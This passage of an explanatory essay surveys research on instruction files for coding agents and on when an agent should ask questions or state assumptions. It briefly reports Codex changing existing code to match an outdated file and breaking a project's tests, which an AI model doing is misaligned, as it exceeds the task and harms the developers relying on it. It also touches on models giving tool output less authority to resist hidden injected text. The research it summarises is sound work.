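The three rules that helped by more than five points were all prohibitions: don't refactor unrelated code, don't install new dependencies and don't modify unrelated files. The four that hurt by more than five points were all positive instructions, such as "follow the existing code style" and "handle edge cases". The other 11 made little difference. The researchers suggest that a prohibition matters only when an agent is about to make a mistake, while a positive instruction gives it something extra to do on every task.

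The evidence for this pattern is weak. Only the rule against refactoring had a statistically significant effect, of 20 points, and one such result among 18 comparisons could easily be due to chance. The pattern also disappears if a rule has to change the success rate by more than ten points to count. Even if the instruction about style lowers the success rate, some developers might accept that, since METR's maintainers rejected many patches that worked but didn't meet the project's standards.

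Zhang and colleagues also compared whole files on 58 problems. The agent solved 50.0% without rules and 63.8% with either a carefully chosen set or files picked at random from other projects. The researchers conclude that the presence of rules matters more than their content. The agent did better with each of the seven kinds of file they tried than without rules, but the 50.0% may have been low by chance. In another experiment on the same problems, the agent solved an average of 60.3% without rules over three runs, and only two of the seven kinds of file beat that figure.

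Models may also follow prohibitions less reliably as a session gets longer. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) measured how well models followed formatting rules over conversations of up to 25 turns. The models it classed as susceptible continued to include a required incident number more reliably than they continued to avoid bullet points. At least one model barely changed. Zhang and colleagues tested single bug fixes, which wouldn't reveal this problem.

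AI systems seem to keep following a rule for longer when it is written in a file. *MTAC-IFBench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn coding tasks, found that compliance fell much less for rules in a project's files than for rules in the user's messages.

### How many rules can an agent follow?

Zhang and colleagues gave their agent between 0 and 50 rules, and its average success rate stayed between 59% and 67%. But success meant that the code passed the tests, which can happen even when the agent ignores most of its rules.

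*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) measured compliance directly and found that most models could handle only one or two constraints at a time while still reaching 90% compliance. The best, GPT-5.5, could handle about six. This is mostly because the probabilities of following each constraint multiply, which also made it hard for a patch to satisfy all of a project's design constraints. If an agent has an independent 98% chance of following each rule, it follows all of 50 rules only 36% of the time. Compliance with an instruction file should be higher than this, because many of its rules won't apply to a given task.

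Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026), in *Constraint decay*, measured how added requirements affect whether agents produce working code. They asked agents to build the server side of a publishing website with 19 fixed operations. The simplest version of the task specified only a web framework, a toolkit for building such servers. The fullest version also required a four-layer structure, a particular database and a particular library for communicating with it. They tested the finished server's behavior with 291 automatic checks.

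Eight combinations of model and harness passed more than half the checks on the simplest version. On the fullest version, their average pass rate was 30 percentage points lower. GPT-5.2's pass rate, for example, fell from 78.2% to 48.0%.

Some requirements lowered scores much more than others, so the number of requirements was probably not the main problem. Requiring the database PostgreSQL lowered scores by 19.3 points on average, compared with 9.1 for the four layers and less than two for a database library. An agent with a free choice can store data in whatever way is easiest, so a compulsory database makes the task harder. GPT-5.2 did better when the task specified the library, passing 48.0% of the checks instead of 27.1%, though each figure comes from only a few tasks. Dente and colleagues think the requirement helped by making the intended approach clearer.

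The requirements in this experiment were in the task rather than in an instruction file, but the results still suggest that the downside of following a rule depends on what the rule requires. Knowing a rule also doesn't guarantee that an agent can apply it. When Yu and colleagues gave agents the relevant design constraints, most of the violations remained.

### When the file and the code disagree

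An instruction can also be wrong about the project. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, compared 3,602 instruction files with the code they described. Only about 2.2% of the references to folders and files were real errors. Rules about which parts of a program may use other parts or outside libraries were less reliable. Of the 184 such rules the researchers could check, existing code broke 33 (18%) on the day the developers wrote them.

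In 26 of those 33 cases, all the offending code was older than the project's first instruction file. Some of these rules described a change the team was still making. One file told agents not to use MUI, a library of ready-made buttons and menus, because the team was removing it. The code imported MUI in 132 places when the team wrote the rule, and still did in 74 when the researchers last checked.

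An agent in such a project sees one convention in the file and another in the code. When Zhu and colleagues gave agents only existing code as a guide, the agents followed it in almost every trial. Xu and Wu tested what happens when an instruction file conflicts with the code. They built 40 small Python projects in which the code consistently used one convention and the file specified another. For example, the file might specify `print` for reporting progress while all the code used Python's logging system. They tested each pair of conventions both ways round, so a model's own preference couldn't explain the results.

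Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex, running GPT-6 Sol, each added a feature to every project twice. Of the choices they made, 90.1% followed the file and 4.2% followed the code. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of its 80 final replies but usually followed the file. Codex mentioned it in two of its 80. In 20 runs, Codex changed existing code to match the file, and in 17 of those runs the changes broke the project's original tests.

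The researchers then added a sentence to the user's personal instruction file, telling agents to follow the existing code when it conflicted with the documentation and to report each inconsistency. With that sentence, 91.4% of choices followed the code, neither agent rewrote existing code, and every run passed its tests.

Xu and Wu think agents favour the file because it reaches the model as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority so that hidden text in a web page can't take control of an agent. The results fit this explanation, but they don't rule out a simpler one, that agents follow whichever source explicitly addresses the choice. Delivering the same file as tool output would help distinguish the two explanations.

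The added sentence works only if the file is the outdated source, as it was in all 40 projects. In the project that was removing MUI, an agent following the same sentence would keep using MUI.

| Why the file and the code disagree | What the team wants in new code | Result of following the code |
|---|---|---|
| The team changed the code and forgot the file | The convention in the code | Right |
| The team wants to change the code and has only started | The convention in the file | Wrong |

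An agent that sees only the current file and code may be unable to tell these situations apart. Including a reason in the instruction can help. For example, "do not use MUI, we are removing it" explains why the old code still uses it. Ghimire and Damian suggest that developers state the target, the current exceptions and the direction of change. Asking for a report, as Xu and Wu's sentence does, is useful in either situation because a person can then correct whichever source is wrong.

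How often instruction files go out of date depends on the team. Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 company projects in which 73.8% of these files had not changed since they were created. In the popular public projects that Zarzycki examined, developers had edited 81.8% of the sets of instructions.

### What each further rule costs

Developers often discover they need a rule when an agent does something they dislike. According to Ghimire and Damian, Cai and colleagues collected 7,310 rules from projects that use AI coding tools and surveyed 99 practitioners. The practitioners mostly changed their rules to correct an AI system's errors, usually by adding a prohibition. Code followed the rules more often after the 160 changes that Cai and colleagues checked, but a rule added in response to an error comes too late to prevent that first error.

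The dependency rules that code already broke probably weren't responses to an agent's mistakes, because they usually concerned code older than any instruction file. When an error does prompt a rule, the developer knows the reason for it, yet Zarzycki found that only 10.8% of projects mention an incident or other evidence anywhere in their instructions. Without that record, a later maintainer may not know whether a rule is still needed, and deleting it can seem riskier than keeping it. Ghimire and Damian cite research that found instruction files keep growing because developers rarely delete old instructions.

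Each rule also adds to the agent's work. In the experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues, developers' files made GPT-5.2 do 20% more reasoning. Written rules, like other fixes, can also have effects their authors didn't expect. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) is a developer's record of 118 agent failures, mostly from six weeks of work. To stop agents from editing out-of-date copies of files, the developer set up a program that updated the copies automatically, but it kept updating them while agents were working on them.

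Rules can conflict, and the number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of rules. Ten rules form 45 pairs, and 50 rules form 1,225. Zhang and colleagues tested five pairs and found one in which each rule helped slightly on its own but the two together did slight harm. The differences were only one or two problems out of 35, so they may be due to chance. The shop's short file contains a clearer conflict. The shop prefers copies and forbids new libraries, but the file doesn't settle which matters more when there is too little memory for an ordinary copy and a new library could store the copy compactly.

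Whether a rule is worth these costs depends on how often it would prevent a mistake and how much the mistake would cost. In an invented example, a project runs 1,000 agent sessions a year, each rule costs $40 a year in checking and extra computing, and agents always obey the rules.

| Choice that the rule settles | Mistakes a year without it | Cost of each mistake | Net gain from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
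| Whether to copy a list | 20 | $15 | $260 |
| How to word one error message | 1 | $15 | −$25 |
| Whether to delete a storage volume | 0.1 | $200,000 | $19,960 |

Rules are therefore worth writing for common mistakes and for very expensive ones. But a project may also involve hundreds of choices like the wording of an error message. If there are 500 of them, and each goes wrong independently in one session out of 1,000, the proportion of sessions with at least one mistake is

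1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

Rules for all 500 choices would cost $20,000 a year and prevent $7,500 worth of mistakes. The project would be better off leaving them open, even though two sessions in five would contain something a person didn't want.

This calculation also assumes that somebody could list the 500 choices in advance. In one of Khatri's tasks, an agent had to keep a program logged in to an online service. The tests required the program to renew its login before it expired, but the agent's version waited for a request to fail and then tried again. One more sentence in the instructions might have settled the choice, but someone writing a general guide to the project would have had little reason to include it.

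A broad priority takes less work to write than hundreds of narrow rules. "Callers expect their data to stay unchanged" applies to sorting, reversing and editing addresses, including in functions that nobody has written yet. But an agent still has to recognise when the priority applies, and people can write down only the priorities they know they have. The owner of the half-finished photo book might not realise that file names matter until the system has changed them.

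## When should an AI system ask, and when should it assume?

An instruction file covers only the choices its author foresaw, so an agent will still face others. Suppose a programmer asks for `by_date` and the project has no rule about copying lists. The agent could ask whether any other code relies on the list's current order. It could write the copying version and mention in its reply that the original list stays unchanged. It could infer a preference from the project's other functions or from corrections the programmer made last week. It could also pick a version without mentioning the choice.

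A question interrupts the programmer, and the agent may have to wait for the reply. A stated assumption lets the work continue, but it helps only if somebody reads it in time. Terry and colleagues would count a note about coding style as a step towards process alignment. Inference takes none of the programmer's time, but a wrong inference gives the programmer no more warning than a silent choice does.

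### What a question is worth

On average, guessing costs the chance of a wrong choice times the cost of correcting it. Asking costs the interruption, as long as the answer settles the matter. So a question pays when

chance of a wrong choice × cost of correcting it > cost of interrupting

In the invented examples below, each question takes two minutes of a programmer's time at $60 an hour, which is $2.

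| Open choice | Chance that the guess is wrong | Cost of correcting it | Expected cost of guessing | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of a new function (cheap to change) | 30% | $1 | $0.30 | Guess |
| Database for a new app (expensive to change after a week) | 20% | $400 | $80 | Ask |
| Which storage volume to delete (irreversible) | 0.1% | $200,000 | $200 | Ask |

The agent is least sure about the function name, but that is the only one of the three choices it shouldn't ask about. It should ask before deleting the volume unless it is more than 99.999% sure. If it asked only when it was less than 90% sure, it would get two of the three choices wrong by asking about the name and deleting the volume without asking.

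In *Value of Information* (2026), Dong, Hu and colleagues built an agent on this principle. To value a question, the agent estimates how good its best action would be after each possible answer, averages over the answers, and subtracts the value of its best action now. It asks the question with the highest value if that value exceeds the penalty for asking, and otherwise acts. The simple rule above is the special case in which the answer removes all doubt.

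The researchers compared this method with confidence thresholds and other approaches on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. It matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives by hand for each task. In a game that mixed low-stakes animal guessing with high-stakes diagnosis, the method scored 14.14 when the penalty for asking questions was very small, compared with 11.49 for the best threshold.

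The cost of interrupting varies too. If the programmer is asleep and waiting overnight would cost $100, the agent should guess the database but still wait before deleting anything. If the same naming question will come up 20 times, guessing costs $6 in total, so it's worth asking once and recording the answer in the instruction file.

Stating an assumption can be a good compromise. Suppose the agent reports its choice of database as it starts, reading the note costs $0.20, and a programmer who disagrees can correct the choice at once for $20. The expected cost is

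$0.20 + 20% × $20 = $4.20

Guessing and leaving a note costs slightly more than asking and far less than the $80 for a silent guess, and the agent never has to stop. With the storage volume, a note helps only if the agent waits for a reply, which is the same as asking.

A question is also useless if no answer would change what the agent does. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) introduces a benchmark that defines the value of a missing fact as the loss that can result from not knowing it. Its controls are facts that make no difference. *CONTRA* (2026) applies a similar test to code by generating programs under different answers to a question and checking whether the programs behave differently. Such a test would discard the question about copying unless it also checked the caller's list.

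### Gaps that agents don't notice

An agent can apply the rule only to choices it has noticed. In most of Dong and colleagues' tasks, the agent began with a list of possibilities, such as 100 animals or 15 diseases, but a real request doesn't come with a list of the choices it leaves open.

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, tested whether deep research agents, which search the web in many steps and write long reports with citations, notice when information is missing from a question. To learn what people leave out, they had three junior researchers use one such agent for two weeks and rewrite any question that got an unsatisfactory answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final version contained information missing from the first. This was most often the scope, such as a period or a group of people (45% of the 176), followed by precise technical terms (37%) and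 preferences about the answer, such as criteria for a comparison (33%).

The researchers then used a language model to remove the same kinds of information from 886 questions in three existing benchmarks, and checked the results by hand. Three agents answered both versions of each question, and another model scored the answers against what the complete question had asked for. The table gives the range across the three benchmarks for questions from which they had removed every kind of detail they could.

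| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–51.0% | 48.0–87.2% | 36–63% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 12.6–18.1% | 7.6–32.6% | 54.7–74.3% | 26–65% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2.0% | 6.0–18.0% | 80.0–92.8% | 40–60% |

The researchers found no evidence that the reports became less truthful. For the two agents whose citations they could check, the share of citations that supported their claims didn't change significantly. But the reports answered a different question. For example, one question concerned a drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of surgery, DR Tulu wrote mostly about people coughing up blood instead of tonsil patients, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

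Some gaps did no harm. When the researchers removed "moderate-to-severe" from a question about a skin disease, the answer covered severe cases anyway and kept its perfect score. Removing only preferences caused a statistically significant drop in just four of nine comparisons. This is mildly reassuring because preferences are the closest thing in this study to a heuristic. But the preferences mostly concerned a report's form, which is easier to change than a program's structure.

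In three of four conditions, answers that stated an assumption lost more quality than answers that showed no awareness of a gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice mainly the gaps that are hardest to fill, so this result does not show that stating assumptions is harmful. The scoring also leaves out the main benefit of a stated assumption, which is that someone who reads "assuming you mean bleeding in the lungs" at the top of a report can stop there and ask again.

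The agents also had little reason to ask. The version of DR Tulu that the junior researchers used couldn't hold a conversation, so a question would have gone unanswered. When GPT-5.4 asked a question instead of answering, the judge probably had little to score, which may explain part of GPT-5.4's drop.

Coding agents also miss gaps in task descriptions. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave agents bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, some complete and some cut down to a vague summary. An ideal agent would ask about every summary and none of the complete reports. The researchers varied the instructions from a note that the agent could ask if anything was unclear to a warning that asking was critical to success.

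| Model | Mild: gaps missed | Mild: needless questions | Strong: gaps missed | Strong: needless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 could mostly tell the two kinds of report apart once it had a strong reason to. Llama asked about nearly everything. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it fixed bugs about as well as Claude Sonnet 4, so a model can be good at programming without being good at judging when to ask. These models are well behind those of late 2026, and the summaries left out more than most real bug reports do.

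Choices of method seem especially easy to miss. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compared what agents had established before writing code with what they needed to know. The agents were most reliable at establishing what the user wanted and how far the task extended. Claude Code was weakest on how the code should be structured, covering 54.2% of the necessary points, while Codex covered only about 42% on both structure and the meaning of the data. In their plans, the agents identified where to make a change more often than how to make it. Claude Code's plans covered 79.7% of the points about location, 64.5% about approach, and 41.6% about constraints and checks.

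### What the answers add

When agents do ask, the answers help a lot. In another experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues required agents to ask about the vague summaries, and a second language model answered from the full bug report. This raised the number of bugs fixed by up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate with the full report, while Llama reached 54% of its own.

Agents that explored the code before asking questions asked better ones. The Claude Sonnet models did this, then asked about what they couldn't find, using about four questions per task. Qwen asked about six and got slightly more information, but it could have looked up some of the answers itself. DeepSeek often asked about technical details that the person reporting the bug was unlikely to know. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to prefer relevant questions that users could answer, and the model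 matched GPT-5's success rate with 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1.

*SWE-Clar* has more recent figures from 100 tasks based on paid freelance jobs. A language model played the client and answered questions using the full requirements.

| Share of tasks passed | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No contact with the client | 6% | 5% |
| Questions before coding | 49% | 39% |
| Full requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

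The first row overstates how valuable questions would be in most work. The tests check that the finished program accepts particular inputs and produces particular outputs, and only the client could supply some of those details. An agent that didn't ask could write a sensible program and still fail. The gap between the second and third rows is more informative. Across nine models, agents stopped asking after obtaining full details of only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements on average, although they could ask unlimited questions. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67% of the tasks.

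*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), tests agents on tasks in which people planted three to five gaps each. For example, one task required an agent to count "quick pit stops" in a racing database without defining "quick". Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it had all the information, but 39.3% when it had to decide what to ask. On software tasks, its success rate fell from 69.1% to 9.4%. Trinh and colleagues chose gaps that an agent could neither look up nor guess, and one missed gap was enough to fail a task. Assuming is safer with everyday requests, because the usual choice is often acceptable.

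The benchmark also shows why an agent can't ask everything at the start. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description. A person reading the request also wouldn't have known that the database lacked a definition of "quick".

An agent that asks late may have to redo work. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of delay by removing a detail from a task and supplying it at a fixed point, whether or not the agent had asked. In tasks that used online tools, an agent that didn't know what to deliver succeeded at least once in three attempts 40% of the time. Supplying that detail after 10% of the work raised this to 78%, but supplying it after 70% made no difference.

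Rules and limits on the work kept more of their value when learned late. In coding tasks with a missing constraint, agents succeeded 56% of the time if they never learned it, 81% if they learned it early and 68% if they learned it near the end. These figures contradict the paper's abstract, which describes late answers of every kind as worse than none. A constraint such as "don't add libraries" may affect one part of a program, whereas a mistaken goal affects all of it. The samples are small, though, and each coding figure is based on at most 31 combinations of model and task.

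When Gulati and colleagues let three models decide whether to ask questions, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The first question came 43% of the way through on average for GPT-5.2 and halfway through for Claude, which is too late to help if the model has misunderstood the goal. In the tests of vague instructions for running live systems, how often models asked also varied widely between combinations of model and harness.

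It therefore makes sense for an agent to read the code first, which takes little effort and changes nothing, and to ask before it starts writing. *SWE-Clar* tested letting agents switch between coding and asking instead, and pass rates fell from 49% to 26% for Luna and from 39% to 13% for Flash. The researchers suspect that the agents confused their earlier assumptions with the client's later answers.

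### Reading a preference from code or past choices

If the evidence already contains the answer, the agent doesn't need to interrupt anyone. The difficulty is telling a preference from an accident. Suppose a programmer either wants functions to copy their input or doesn't care, and the agent considers these equally likely. The project has three functions that return lists, and all three copy. Someone who cared would always produce this pattern. Someone who didn't care but copied out of habit 80% of the time would produce it in 0.8³ ≈ 51% of cases. The chance that the programmer cares is then

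1 ÷ (1 + 0.51) ≈ 66%

So three examples out of three raise the chance that the programmer has a preference only from 50% to 66%. If programmers without a preference copied only 10% of the time, the same three examples would raise it to 99.9%, because an unusual choice is much stronger evidence of a preference than a common one. And if a coding agent wrote all three functions, they may reflect only that agent's default, which a later agent following them could mistake for the programmer's preference.

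AI agents don't seem to weigh examples very carefully. Zhu and colleagues told agents to follow a project's conventions and varied which files contained an unusual choice. Agents adopted the choice 96% of the time when it appeared in the three files most closely related to the new feature, but only 4% of the time when it appeared in three similar files for another part of the program. Favouring closely related code is reasonable, but moving a single example from one closely related file to another could change adoption from 0% to 100%. The original programmer may have meant nothing by putting it in one file rather than the other.

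*Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful method. A language model proposes a rule from a few examples, then a program finds other code the rule should cover, and the model looks for counterexamples. The paper illustrates this with Jinja, a Python library for producing web pages. Several Jinja functions take a list and return one value, and some of these return a special "undefined" value when the list is empty. The model first proposed that all of them did. But `sum` returns zero for an empty list and `join` returns an empty string, so the model narrowed the rule to functions that pick one item from the list, such as `first` and `max`.

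The method also checks whether examples are independent. Jinja's `min` and `max` use the same code, so their agreement counts as one decision rather than two. If a question remains, the system searches the project's history.

He and colleagues gave the resulting rules to agents working on 121 tasks. Compliance with the projects' rules rose by 7% to 11% relative to agents without them, and by 32% to 45% for requirements such as adding an entry to the list of changes. The researchers judged 86% of a sample of the inferred rules correct, so agents that treated every rule as firm would sometimes enforce a preference nobody had. A rule can also describe the code correctly when the maintainers no longer want the pattern, as in the project that was phasing out MUI.

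A project's history can help with that. In *Learning to Commit* (2026), an agent attempts old tasks without seeing the solutions, compares its work with what the developers did, and records the differences as lessons for later. The agent thus learns how the developers change code as well as what the code looks like now. But such lessons can go out of date, as the Django developers' changes of mind about `distinct()` show.

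A person's past choices raise the same problem. In Dong and colleagues' flight task, the agent sees five earlier choices by a traveller and must predict the next. Each flight has eight features, including the price, the airline and the number of stops. A traveller who always took the nonstop flight may have picked it for the airline or the price. Five choices aren't enough to tell which of the eight features mattered, so the agent uses them to form a first estimate and then asks about whatever could still change its recommendation. An agent could treat a programmer's corrections the same way. A programmer who asks it to undo an in-place sort might prefer copies in general, or might have other code that needs that one list in its original order.

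### People who haven't decided yet

All these methods assume that the user already has a preference. In the studies of clarifying questions, the simulated user has complete answers from the start, and the agent only has to extract them. Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Alignment has a Fantasia Problem*, argue that real users often start with a vague aim and work out what they want by trying things, comparing options and changing their minds. The title refers to the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to do his chores and wakes to a flood.

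On their account, an AI system that turns a vague request straight into a finished product makes decisions the user hasn't reached yet. The user may have to redo the work later, settle for the result because it was the first one they saw, or feel satisfied at first and regret it afterwards. A student who receives a full set of solutions, for example, has finished the homework without learning the subject. Asking more questions won't necessarily help, because people can't report a preference they haven't formed. A record of past behaviour won't necessarily help either, because people are most likely to be undecided about unfamiliar tasks, for which they have no record.

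Some evidence suggests that requests develop in this way. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites a study by Tang and colleagues of 11,579 programming sessions, in which developers rarely specified a task fully at the start and instead refined their requests as they went. In the freelance conversations behind *SWE-Clar*, about 31% of the requirements that clients added later came after the first quarter of the conversation. Neither finding shows whether people were still deciding what they wanted or had just not mentioned it. Jo and colleagues support their argument with research on human behaviour and a set of example conversations, but don't measure how often the problem occurs.

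They propose that a system should first work out how far the user has got. Someone with only a topic for an essay might get a choice of angles, and someone with a full outline might get a draft. To decide whether to gather more information first, the system would minimise

expected cost of a wrong response + λ × cost of gathering more information

This is the same trade-off as in the rule for asking, with a weight, λ, that the developer sets. Here, the harm from a wrong response is defined more broadly and includes harm the user may notice only later, such as the student's lost learning.

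The main objection is that settling everything before acting wastes time when mistakes are cheap to undo. Jo and colleagues acknowledge that users prefer quick responses and little effort, and that slowing them down for their own good can be paternalistic. One of their own proposed measures supports the objection. It scores premature action at each step as

commitment to one answer × the user's lack of clarity × effort of revising later

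If the first two are 0.9 and 0.8, the score is 21.6 when revising takes 30 minutes and 0.72 when it takes one minute.

When someone hasn't decided what they want, showing them a draft can also work better than asking questions. Suppose a shop owner wants a page that shows the day's orders but has no layout in mind. Answering ten questions at $2 each would cost $20, and several of the answers would be guesses. If each draft costs $1 to produce and $2 of the owner's time to review, three drafts cost $9 and let the owner see the options. The poor results for mixing questions with coding in *SWE-Clar* aren't evidence against this, because its simulated client knew every requirement from the beginning.

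The objection is weaker where the first draft influences what the person then wants. An owner who sees three versions of the same table may never think of a calendar, however easy the change would be. Offering drafts that differ on the open choice would reduce this problem. The objection also fails where the person benefits from doing the work, as the student does.

A mistake is easy to undo only while the old version exists. If the agent renames copies of the photos and leaves the originals alone, the owner of the photo book will still have the old names if they turn out to matter a month later.
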